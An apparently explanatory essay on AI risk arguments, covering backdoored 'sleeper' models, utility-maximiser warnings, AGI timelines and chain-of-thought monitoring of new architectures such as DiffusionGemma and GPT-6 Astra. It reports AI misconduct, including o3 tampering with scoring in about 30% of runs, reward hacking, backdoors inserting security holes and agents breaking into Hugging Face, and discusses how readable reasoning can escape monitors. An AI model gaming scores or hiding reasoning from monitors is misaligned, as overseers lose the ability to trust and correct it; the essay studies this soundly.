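The claim that gradient descent would remove a secret plot has held up less well. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard safety training left the hidden behaviour largely in place, especially in the largest models. Gradient descent changes what affects the training score, and behaviour that never appears during safety training barely affects that score. But a follow-up study supported the premise about access to a model's internals. A simple detector applied to the models' internal activity predicted when they were about to misbehave, ranking bad cases above good ones more than 99% of the time, although someone still had to suspect the models and check.

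Access is also limited to certain people. A company that rents a model from a developer sees only the text the model produces, and so does a government with no right to inspect it. If a developer publishes the model's weights, anyone can alter them, including people who want to remove the model's restraints.

*Alignment will happen by default* makes a newer case for optimism that relies more on how models have behaved. It argues that present models are not good enough at hiding their reasoning to scheme unnoticed, and that nobody has caught one scheming to take over the world, so there is little reason to expect later models to suddenly start. That is a fair induction about models trained in similar ways. But the Anthropic experiment shows that a small change can matter a lot, since one sentence in the instructions determined whether the same starting model became much worse or only slightly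 worse.

### Warnings that assumed a design

Arguments for danger can depend on a design just as much. Many of the best-known ones imagined a machine that maximises expected utility. Such a machine has an explicit function U that rates every outcome o, and it chooses the action a with the highest value of

sum over all outcomes of P(o | a) × U(o).

Suppose U counts only whether the coffee arrives. One plan has a 99% chance of delivering it and does no damage. Another has a 99.1% chance and burns down the kitchen. The machine picks the second plan, because U gives the kitchen no weight. According to the argument, programmers will always leave out something people value, and a powerful enough maximiser will destroy it for the smallest gain in U.

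Karnofsky complained in 2012 that the Singularity Institute had assumed this design. One paper that its supporters recommended had defined AI as a system with goals that it tries to achieve by acting in the world, which excluded other designs by definition. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, made the same criticism of the wider literature and traced the assumption to an idealised model of human decision makers. *Another argument against utility-centric alignment paradigms* finds it throughout Nick Bostrom's influential 2014 book *Superintelligence*, most of which discusses an AI whose goals are fixed from the moment someone turns it on. Language models are different because nobody writes a utility function for them, and what they pursue varies with the prompt.

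In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, recalled that a few years earlier AGI had looked likely to come from agents trained from scratch on games. Those agents would have aimed at simple scores, such as winning or surviving, and would have known little about human values. Leike counted the arrival of language models as good news, but insisted that developers must show that each new system is safe, not just point out how the situation has changed. Reinforcement learning on scored tasks has since returned, but today's agents, unlike the ones he described, start out with detailed knowledge of what people value.

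What language models learn in training also counts against warnings about a machine that takes a wish too literally. *Alignment is proven tractable* collects several of these warnings, including the comparison with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Singularity Institute, imagined a device that is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and does so by blowing up the building. A language model asked for help with a fire recommends calling the fire brigade. TIME reported in a profile of Paul Christiano, one of the main architects of RLHF, that alignment researchers no longer worry about having to spell out such wishes, because people can show a model what they want by rating its answers.

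Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute, had long treated specifying a function that rates outcomes roughly as people would as a hard problem. In October 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could rate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person when asked. He concluded that an important part of the alignment problem had proved easier than MIRI had expected, and that its researchers ought to admit it.

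MIRI's researchers replied that Barnett had misread them. Yudkowsky distinguished getting human values into an AI's predictions from getting them into its preferences, and said that MIRI had always been concerned with the preferences. In his view, a superintelligence would obviously understand what people want, and the danger was that it would not care. MIRI's Rob Bensinger had already drawn this distinction in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Barnett answered that he had never accused them of expecting a superintelligence to be ignorant of human values. He was arguing that people now had a usable function for human values outside the AI, which they could inspect and train other systems against, and that MIRI had written as if obtaining one would be very difficult.

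Barnett was right about much of what the public had heard. The stories about Midas and the exploding building are frightening because the wish is incomplete, so a listener would naturally conclude that the hard part is stating the wish. MIRI was right to reply that a good judge of outcomes doesn't produce an agent that acts on those judgements. A judge that works well on ordinary cases may also fail when it is used to train another system. If GPT-4 wrongly approved one bad answer in a thousand, it would judge ordinary answers very well, but a system that produced a thousand different bad answers would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Reinforcement learning would then make answers like that one more common.

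In June 2025, METR found that o3 tampered with the scoring or otherwise cheated in 39 of 128 runs, about 30%, on one set of research tasks. METR asked it ten times whether such behaviour was what the user wanted, and it answered no every time. The model cheated despite understanding the request, so the older warnings about literal-minded machines do not describe this behaviour. On a larger and more varied set of tasks, where o3 usually could not see the scoring code, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 runs.

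## The argument that AGI needs a new design and is therefore far off, 2022 to 2026

Most earlier reassurances depended on the design of the day lasting, but supporters of a newer one assume that it will be replaced. They hold that language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people can do, so somebody will first have to invent a different kind of machine. Since nobody has, they conclude that the danger is far off.

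LeCun has come close to arguing that AGI needs a new design and is therefore far off. In a 2022 paper he proposed a different design, which would learn a model of the world, use it to predict the results of possible actions, and plan accordingly. In May 2024 he wrote that before anyone urgently works out how to control machines much smarter than people, somebody needs the beginnings of a design for one smarter than a house cat. But a low opinion of language models does not require someone to be calm about AI risk. Marcus thinks as little of them as LeCun does, yet in 2023 he signed an open letter asking companies to stop training the largest ones for six months.

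Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Language models cannot become AGI, however large developers make them.
2. AGI therefore needs a new design.
3. Finding and developing a new design will take a long time.
4. AI will not be seriously dangerous before AGI.
5. So serious danger is far off.

People usually state the first, second and fourth steps and leave out the third. The first is disputed, but it could be true even if language models keep improving, just as chess programs get stronger every year without getting any closer to running a company. The fourth is doubtful, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from able to do most human work. The argument depends mostly on the third step, which the first two don't support. Rutherford was right that nuclear power would need something other than a proton beam, and Hahn and Strassmann found it five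 years later. In the probability formula, the third step is the claim that P(S) will stay high for a long time.

### Alexander's estimate

Scott Alexander replied to this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). He accepted for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new design and asked how different that design would have to be. As he describes the sceptics, LeCun thinks the first AGI may still use deep learning (training networks with many layers) but will not be a language model, while Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Alexander then estimated how long an advance of each size might take using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that whatever has lasted for some time will probably last about as long again.

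The rule follows from one assumption. Suppose that a period has lasted a years so far and will last T years in all. If there is nothing special about the present moment, it is equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, so the fraction already over, a/T, is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The period will last at least t more years if T is at least a + t, which means that a/T is at most a/(a + t). The probability of this is

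P(at least t more years) = a/(a + t).

This equals one half when t = a, so the median wait is as long as the period so far. It equals three quarters when t = a/3, which leaves a 25% chance that the period ends sooner. In 2026 the transformer was nine years old, which gives a median wait of nine years for an equally important advance and a 25% chance of one within three. Deep learning, which Alexander dates from 2010, gives a median of 16 years and a 25% chance within a little over five. He concluded that even someone who thinks AGI needs another advance of this size should allow a 25% chance that the advance comes in the next three to five years. People who expect language models to become AGI without such an advance expect AGI at about the same time.

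The result depends heavily on the starting event. Alexander lists several milestones on the way to today's models, and the formula gives a different answer for each:

| Most recent advance of the required size | Years since, in 2026 | 25% chance of another within | Median wait | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron, 1967 | 59 | 19.7 years | 59 years | 8% |
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 24% |
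| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 36% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback, 2022 | 4 | 1.3 years | 4 years | 56% |
| Models that reason before answering, 2024 | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 71% |

Choosing a row requires a theory of what language models lack, which the formula does not provide. LeCun's view fits the transformer row, while Marcus's may call for an advance as large as deep learning. The size of an advance is also hard to judge at the time. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) introduced the transformer mainly as a better way to translate between languages. If someone has already published the next important design, the formula is wrong to include a further wait for it.

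The estimate also rests on a single observation. In 1976, nine years after the first date in the table, the same calculation would have given the same 25% chance within three years, but deep learning arrived 34 years later. A wait that long was consistent with the formula, which gave it a probability of 9/43, or about 21%. But Alexander's list omits the popularisation of backpropagation in 1986. If that was an equally large advance, the wait from 1976 was ten years, very close to the formula's median.

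The assumed distribution matters less, at least for the early years. Lindy's law gives a 10% chance that the transformer's successor takes more than 81 years. If advances instead arrive at a constant average rate, with the same nine-year median, there is a 10% chance that it takes more than 30 years. Alexander thinks the rate stays roughly constant when a growing number of researchers makes up for discoveries getting harder. The chance reaches 25% after 3 years under Lindy's law and after 3.7 years under a constant rate.

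But an advance as important as the transformer might still not produce AGI. If only half of such advances would, the 25% falls to 12.5%. Development could also add years. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, and another such delay would turn Alexander's three years into eight. He answers that companies spent most of those five years building up to larger models and now have the computers. This is a good answer for a design that runs well on today's chips, but a weaker one for a design that needs different hardware.

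*New Paradigms Won't Save You* also argues that the date of the new design may hardly matter. Companies will not risk money on other designs while larger language models keep getting better. If the improvement ever stops, Alexander expects a few months of confusion while companies try existing proposals, before progress resumes at the old rate. METR's measurements fit this so far, since the length of tasks models could complete kept growing through the switch to models that reason before answering. But that switch did not require a new architecture, and "a few months" is a guess. Researchers spent more than twenty years looking for a good way to train networks with several layers, although with far less money.

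This argument is in some tension with the estimate, because if companies neglect other designs while language models improve, new designs should arrive more slowly than the number of researchers would suggest. Chollet thought in 2024 that this was already happening. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, reprinted his remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet has since brought his forecast for AGI forward.

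All this makes Alexander's figure of three years a weak forecast, but he only needed to show that a short wait is not very unlikely. By his formula, the chance of an advance within five years falls below 5% only when the last one is more than 95 years old, which is longer than electronic computers have existed. Anyone who says the new design is certainly decades away needs evidence about that design, such as which problems researchers must solve first and how fast they are solving them.

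### Byrnes on a brain-like design

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who draws on neuroscience, agrees that language models will not become AGI, and this makes him more worried. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts a design that learns the way the human brain does. The cortex consists of about 100 million similarly structured units, and the instructions for building a brain fit in the human genome. With this one design, humans have learned to farm, do mathematics and run companies. Byrnes infers that a fairly simple learning algorithm can do all of this, and that somebody will eventually find it. He thinks it will probably take 5 to 25 years, though he stresses that nobody knows. Alexander's formula for the transformer gives a middle 50% range of 3 to 27 years without using any neuroscience.

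Byrnes expects the last stage to be very fast. He guesses that getting from a seemingly irrelevant design to superintelligence will take at most 30 person-years of research and about two calendar years, and that a single training run might be enough. Language models learn quickly at first because they imitate what people have written, but he expects them to slow down once they have absorbed it. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, so by the time it was useful, it would also be able to go further than people had. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled player but little more to surpass the best.

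Byrnes also thinks that training such a system would take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. If so, tens of thousands of people could train one, and governments that monitor large data centres would not notice. Safety researchers would have no weaker version in everyday use to learn from. He therefore wants them to prepare while the design still looks unimportant, even if the system is 25 years away.

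A reader's comment on *Foom & Doom 1* makes a good case for a slower arrival. The commenter argues that somebody would first build a cruder version, probably combine it with language models, and run it on a large cluster to make up for its inefficiency. The commenter expects this system to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Chess and Go programs also took many years to get through the human range, and the commenter estimates that even AlphaZero's method would need 30 to 300 times as much computation to go from skilled play to a level far above the best human.

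How much that matters depends on where the process starts. Many companies and universities could get 300 gaming cards, but nobody could quickly build a cluster 300 times as large as today's biggest. Byrnes bases his low figure on his view of what the brain computes, which he defends in another essay. The human brain is good evidence that a general learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence about how quickly engineers would improve their first poor copy of it.

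Byrnes expected language models to help find the new design only as search engines and programming tools do, not as independent researchers. That expectation already looks doubtful. To explain how a simple idea could escape everyone for so long, he pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that remained open despite a million-dollar prize. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled it. His comparison still holds, since people had missed the solution for more than 160 years, but AI that can help find such a proof is more than a search engine and could speed up the search for new designs. On 4 December 2026, in *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2026) still maintained that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful.

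### Why a brain-like design could be harder to align

Byrnes thinks the new design would also lack pretraining, the main thing that makes today's models behave well. According to *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), pretraining turns what a model reads directly into what it tends to write, so the model picks up people's habits, including decent ones, along with their knowledge. He illustrates how much pretraining contributes by guessing at a model's chance of producing one hard mathematical proof: it might be 10⁻⁵⁰ with no training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after human feedback, and 30% after reinforcement learning on checkable problems. On these guesses, pretraining supplies 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten by which training improves the chance.

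Brains do not copy in this way. Someone who sees Ahmed queueing for ice cream learns where to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. Byrnes expects a brain-like AI to treat everything it observes about people as this kind of information. Its wants would come from a reward function that programmers write, and programs have often exploited mistakes in such functions. One playing Tetris paused the game indefinitely to avoid losing. He predicts that a brain-like AI will deceive and exploit people unless its reward function makes kindness rewarding in itself, as human social instincts seem to, and nobody yet knows how to write such a function.

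If the brain shows that a simple algorithm can produce general intelligence, it also shows that the same algorithm, given suitable innate drives, can produce people who care about each other. Byrnes accepts this and is trying to find out how those drives work. Turner's argument that reward need not become a network's goal offers little reassurance, because it does not cover the kind of machine Byrnes expects, which learns a model of the world and plans with it.

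No such machine exists, so Byrnes's warning depends on an assumed design as much as LeCun's reassurance does. But part of the warning also applies to language models, which Byrnes expects to become less trustworthy as developers rely less on human text and more on rewarding success at tasks.

### How much safety research would carry over

If the design changes, research on today's models may lose some of its value. In 2023 the safety writer Thane Ruthenis argued that we can learn almost nothing about AGI from current models. In this view, whatever keeps language models safe also limits them. A system that cannot plan privately towards a goal will neither plot against anyone nor do the work of an outstanding scientist. Companies want that work, so they will look for a change that removes the limit. Ruthenis described a researcher who correctly concludes that language models are safe, then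 makes one small improvement to the architecture. The researcher still thinks of the result as a language model, and so has no reason to notice that the conclusion no longer applies.

Ruthenis also wrote that developers could make language models a thousand times larger without risk of a takeover, provided that they kept the training setup of the time. Developers soon changed that setup by making reinforcement learning a much larger part of training. Ruthenis had not expected language models to make outstanding scientific discoveries, but by 2026 they were settling famous conjectures. Either the limit on what language models could do was higher than Ruthenis thought, or the change in training had removed part of it.

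Critics replied that a system might do all its complicated planning in written text that people could read, and still be capable enough to automate research. One of them put the chance of this at about 15%. Another objected to using humans as the model for AGI, since most people do not try to destroy the world. Ruthenis conceded that "nearly no data" was an exaggeration and that present systems provide evidence about how training methods work. This left the narrower claim that the computations inside today's networks may not resemble those inside an AGI.

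In 2026 a researcher who planned to work on aligning language models examined which of the main alignment methods would still work on a system with a new design. The researcher assumed that the new system would be at least as capable as current models but not vastly superhuman, and that people could train it to do particular things.

| Method | Would it carry over? | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests, such as giving a system chances to deceive | Largely, because they need only its inputs and outputs | The same behaviour may have a different cause |
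| Training experiments, such as rewarding cheating and seeing what else changes | Largely, because researchers can repeat them | Misconduct that researchers train in may differ from misconduct that arises by itself |
| Breaking internal activity down into a few active parts | Perhaps, if different systems form similar concepts | They may not |
| Reading chains of thought | Poorly | The system may not write its reasoning down |

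This convincingly answers the claim that the research would be worthless. But repeating a test on a new kind of system is easier than interpreting the result. A questionnaire that reliably identifies language models that flatter their users might predict nothing about another kind of system, so researchers would have to check it against behaviour again. The analysis also expects language models to help build and monitor their successors. If they do, their honesty matters even if the dangerous system is of another kind.

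The group that identified the "fixity of structure" premise is more pessimistic about inspecting a system's internals. Its project is called MoSSAIC, for management of substrate-sensitive AI capabilities. The connection strengths in a network have meaning only within a particular architecture, which runs on particular software and chips, and a researcher who studies them assumes that these lower layers will not change. When developers moved from recurrent networks to transformers, researchers needed new inspection methods because attention let information skip the word-by-word path that the older methods followed.

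Mamba, an architecture that carries forward a running state instead of using ordinary attention, is a more recent and milder example. In 2024 researchers showed that its calculations are mathematically equivalent to a hidden form of attention, but they still had to alter tools built for transformers before using them on Mamba.

MoSSAIC cites a 1996 experiment in which Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary search to configure a programmable chip to distinguish two audio tones. Some parts of the resulting circuit were not connected to the path between input and output, but the chip did not work properly without them. They affected neighbouring parts electromagnetically, which a diagram of the logic would not show. An AI that designs other AIs might find similar tricks.

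The Mamba case suggests that researchers can often adapt their tools if they have time. Alexander and Byrnes both give reasons to think researchers may not have much. If Byrnes is right about the last stage, they would have at most two years after the new design began to look important.

### Gradual change that depends on institutions

Some people, including Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to change society gradually without assuming anything about its architecture. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they call AI normal in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They accept that it could transform society but deny that it is like a separate species. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, some disappointed users adopted their thesis. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor suggested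 that these users might not have understood the thesis, which had never depended on models being weak.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the pace of social change will depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on what AI can do. For example, AI may find candidate drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and companies find better ways to test the drugs.

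They also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they doubt that it can do so yet, because they see a widening gap between tasks a computer can check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This part of their case does depend on current systems, and they plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

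The main argument made by Kapoor and colleagues would still hold if AI's architecture changed, because a hospital has to test a new drug whether a transformer or a brain-like machine proposed it. The argument assumes that AI has its effects through organisations that can delay or refuse it. This is reasonable for medicine and most other businesses, but weaker for a cyberattack, since Hugging Face had no chance to refuse the agents that broke in. Kapoor and colleagues do not think slow adoption is enough protection. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and call for more work on helping society withstand the harm these might do.

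## Readable reasoning as a safeguard, 2025 to 2026

People who offered reassurances about AI often didn't say which design they were assuming. In July 2025, 41 researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published a reassurance that did specify the design. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) pointed out that reasoning models work through hard problems in text that people can read. A developer can therefore have a second AI system read this chain of thought and flag signs that the model intends to misbehave, so that someone can block the action or investigate. They said this opportunity might not last, and that a new architecture was one of the things that could end it.

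Safety researchers were already using models' readable reasoning. When models exploited flaws in their training tasks or followed malicious instructions on a website, their reasoning had often shown it, in phrases such as "Let's hack". One reason is that developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer, so a model gets no direct reward for leaving a bad intention out of its chain of thought.

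### Why a transformer has to write out long reasoning

Inside a transformer, information moves up from each layer to the next, and attention carries it forward from earlier tokens to later ones. It cannot move back down, so a result from the top layer reaches the bottom layer only if the model writes it out as a token. Suppose a model has 60 layers and a problem takes 200 steps, each of which depends on the one before and uses at least one layer. The model can complete at most 60 steps in a pass, so it has to write something down at least three times before it finishes. The TC⁰ theorems describe the same limit for very long inputs.

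This means that the model must write something, but not that people will understand it. For that, Korbak and colleagues relied on pretraining, since a model that has learned to predict human writing tends to use words as people do. They called the combination the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer has to use its chain of thought as working memory because of its architecture, and by default people can understand what it writes because of its training.

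Models also tend to write out reasoning when they could do a task without it. Korbak and colleagues trusted this habit less than reasoning a model needs to write out, because a model might drop the habit if training penalised long reasoning or if it learned that someone was reading. They did not know how much of monitoring's success so far was due to habit rather than necessity. They also warned that an innocent-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety when the model could do the task without writing, and that some dangerous acts may take little reasoning.

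Four developments, in their view, could make chains of thought less informative:

- Developers might greatly increase reinforcement learning. Rewards for correct answers give a model no reason to keep its reasoning legible, and some earlier models trained on outcomes had drifted away from ordinary English.
- Developers might train the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive. It could then stop reflecting how the model reaches its decisions.
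- Training might affect the chain of thought indirectly. The same connection strengths produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model to give answers that look good can also change its reasoning.
- Developers might adopt an architecture with latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal numbers. Such a model might never need to put its reasoning into words.

Only the last of these involves a new architecture, and the other three could happen to a transformer whose design stayed the same. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how well people can monitor each model, publish the results, and take them into account before training or releasing it. They also asked any developer who went ahead with an architecture that people could not monitor in this way to record the decision in the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release. They thus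 stated their scope premise and said how it might stop being true, which few people offering a reassurance had done before.

### Opaque serial depth

The argument so far doesn't say how much a model can do before it has to write. In March 2026 David Lindner and Rohin Shah, who had both signed the position paper, and their Google DeepMind colleague Jonah Brown-Cohen proposed a way to measure it. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation steps that a model can perform without passing through a state people can read. These two lines show the idea:

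- question → 10 steps → **word** → 10 steps → **word** → 10 steps → answer
- question → 10 steps → **numbers** → 10 steps → **numbers** → 10 steps → answer

Both models perform 30 steps in a row. The first has an opaque serial depth of 10 because a reader can check its progress after every 10 steps. The second has a depth of 30 because nothing between the question and the answer is readable.

To count the steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues break a network down into simple operations with at most two inputs each. Operations that can run side by side count as one step. Adding four numbers therefore takes two steps, one to add two pairs at the same time and one to add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. They work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

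| Part of the network | Multiply by the weights | Add up the results | Apply the unit's response | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | | | | 9 |

The formal definition of depth uses the shortest arrangement of reasonable size that computes the same function, which might take fewer steps than the network's own layout. Finding that arrangement is usually impractical, but any arrangement that works gives an upper bound. The tiny network's own layout has 9 steps, so its true depth is at most 9. An upper bound is useful here because it limits how much hidden reasoning a model could do.

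For Gemma 3 27B, the bound is 11,322 + 20 × log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Making the text 128 times as long adds only 140 steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that computes such bounds in seconds. Its results for the Gemma 3 models were 27% to 29% higher than bounds that took hours to work out by hand.

They then compared architectures. The last column below shows the approximate length, in layers, of the longest unreadable path, using their formulas for an invented model with 60 layers that produces 10,000 tokens or internal "thoughts".

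| Design | How unreadable information can travel | Longest unreadable path |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Up through the layers once | 60 |
| Recurrent network | Up through the layers, and from each token to the next | About 10,000 |
| Latent chain of thought | From the top layer back to the bottom after every thought | 600,000 |
| Unreadable memory that lasts between conversations | Through any number of earlier conversations | No limit |

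The result depends heavily on which states count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues admit that deciding this takes judgement. They suggest testing whether someone who sees only those states can answer questions about what the model did. They also suggest looking at the model's training, since states it learned by imitating human writing are more likely to make sense to people. Depth also measures only how much hidden reasoning a design allows, and a model may use much less.

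### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind soon had a new design to try the measure on. DiffusionGemma fills in a block of 256 tokens at once instead of writing them one after another. It starts with random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, keeping the tokens it is confident about and replacing the others. Each revision passes the current tokens to the next, along with a list of numbers for every position. The list blends the model's representations of possible tokens, weighted by how probable the model considers each one. If a position has a 60% chance of being "cat" and a 40% chance of being "dog", the numbers contain some of both, but a person reading the block sees only one word.

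In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the opaque serial depth of DiffusionGemma and of Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it is based on, using a text of 256,000 tokens for both.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Relative to Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the states between revisions are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 |
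| DiffusionGemma, if those states are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 |

The highest figure assumes all 48 revisions, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third. The design could still be nearly as transparent as an ordinary transformer or many times less transparent, depending on whether people could read what passed between revisions.

In their first test, Engels and colleagues reduced the information in those numbers. They kept either the eight most probable tokens at each position or only the tokens with a probability above 3%, and removed the model's preferences among the rest. With either restriction, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science, so the information they removed wasn't necessary for these tasks.

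Engels and colleagues next checked whether the remaining tokens made sense to a reader. They ran the model on 800 prompts from real users and compared the tokens it was considering with the text it finally produced. A token counted as understandable if it matched the final token at that position or one up to ten positions away, or was close in meaning to one of these. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of tokens counted as understandable even at the first revision, so most of what passed between revisions was guesses about the coming text. In the version that always kept eight tokens, the model had usually settled on one of them by late in the process. The other seven were probably noise, but the researchers could not rule out that these carried hidden reasoning.

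The third test used tasks from OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In some of them, researchers change the prompt in a way that alters how the model behaves, and a monitor has to work out from the model's text what influenced its behaviour. Monitors did about equally well with DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4. This is weaker evidence about the new design because DiffusionGemma writes long answers one block at a time, and so reasons partly like an ordinary model. DiffusionGemma also never misbehaved on the only available test of whether monitors can spot misconduct, so that test couldn't be used to compare the two models.

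Engels and colleagues did find reasoning that was missing from the finished text. They asked DiffusionGemma to continue a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones, but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. In some runs it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following terms, and only then replaced it with "Gold". The 3 was visible in the revisions but not in the final answer.

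They warned that their results might not hold for later models. DiffusionGemma's blending step pushes its internal numbers towards those for real tokens. A model with a different design, or one trained with much more reinforcement learning for correct outcomes, might pass on numbers that nobody could translate. They asked developers to repeat the tests on each new model. The reassurance mostly held for DiffusionGemma despite the change of architecture, but researchers had to run experiments to find that out.

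### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Less information was available about the next design to cause concern. On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model's performance but would make it reveal less of its thinking. The technique was recurrent depth, also known as looping. A looped transformer passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes a token. In Raschka's example, a model uses a stack of 22 layers twice, so the stack acts like one of 44. The developer gets more computation from the same number of stored connection strengths.

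Raschka pointed out that looping only adds hidden computation before each token, as extra ordinary layers would, and doesn't stop a model from writing out its reasoning. A looped model may need to write out less of its reasoning, as may any larger model. Some of the coverage made looping sound more drastic than it is. For example, Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, described a looped transformer as a model whose only readable output is its final answer.

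Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, said that the new technique, if OpenAI really had used it, might be "the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was accurate, OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the agents' chains of thought had been one of the only ways investigators could piece together the Hugging Face break-in. Several experts in Kahn's article worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

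Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, answered within hours. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an essay posted the next day, quotes him as saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race towards models that nobody could monitor. Constantin (2026) noted in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that people on both sides of the argument had written the 2025 position paper together. Pachocki and Greenblatt had both signed it.

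Pachocki's figure was reassuring in one respect, because a model within a factor of two of GPT-4 cannot reason for thousands of passes without writing anything, whereas a model with a latent chain of thought could. The essay also accepts that monitoring 32 layers used twice is not inherently harder than monitoring 64 layers used once, and guesses that Astra runs its loop three or four times.

Greenblatt replied that OpenAI might have set the number of loops low for the release and still be able to raise it later with little or no further training. A developer who wants a deeper ordinary transformer has to train a new one, which is slow and expensive. It is unclear whether adding loops would be worthwhile. According to an AI-compiled literature survey in the essay, one experimental model with 3.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) ran up to 64 loops, but the largest published looped model,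 with 20 billion parameters, used only two. If extra loops stop being useful that early, companies have little reason to add hundreds.

GPT-4, the model used for comparison, dates from 2023, and its depth is secret. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a Redwood Research paper, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that OpenAI's best models just before Astra were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower. If so, Astra could be two or three times as deep as the models it replaced.

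Even a doubling might make a large difference. Researchers have estimated the length of the tasks that models can complete without writing any reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. Among models with public weights, that length appeared to double with each 1.3-fold increase in the number of layers. If this held exactly, doubling the layers would make it about six times as long. The essay's writer, who worked on these estimates, is not very confident in the 1.3 and expects loops to help less than new layers would. But nobody outside OpenAI could tell from "a factor of two" how much less Astra needed to write.

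Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, another signatory of the position paper, doubted that such limits mean much. The specialists in circuit complexity he asked agreed that a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low. He wrote that a depth in the hundreds would be "a fake bound". This objection applies to large ordinary transformers too. Some problems may still require written reasoning, but the objection makes it doubtful that every dangerous plan would be among them.

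### OpenAI's other explanations

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, said Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI did not attribute this to the architecture. The company says in Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that nobody intended this. Pachocki had already said that monitoring was getting harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes", and he gave three of them in his 6 September essay.

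The first concerns what developers train. OpenAI tries not to train the chain of thought, so that a model has no incentive to hide anything there. According to Pachocki, the company hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first such model, from users mainly because showing it would have created pressure to clean it up. But newer models reason while they exchange messages with people, other AI systems and software tools. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, and now find it difficult to separate them from the reasoning they want to leave alone.

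Pachocki's second reason is that models have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and at controlling it. The third is that improved pretraining has made them much more capable when they don't write out any reasoning.

This last change can happen without added depth, because depth sets only the maximum number of steps a model can complete in one pass. A poorly trained model with 60 layers might have to write after every small step, while a better one of the same depth might complete ten such steps in a pass. Fewer tasks then require written reasoning, which Korbak and colleagues had listed among the limits of their proposal in 2025. According to Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), Greenblatt wrote after Astra's release that it seemed able to solve hard competition mathematics problems "entirely in its head". Better pretraining or additional depth could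 explain that.

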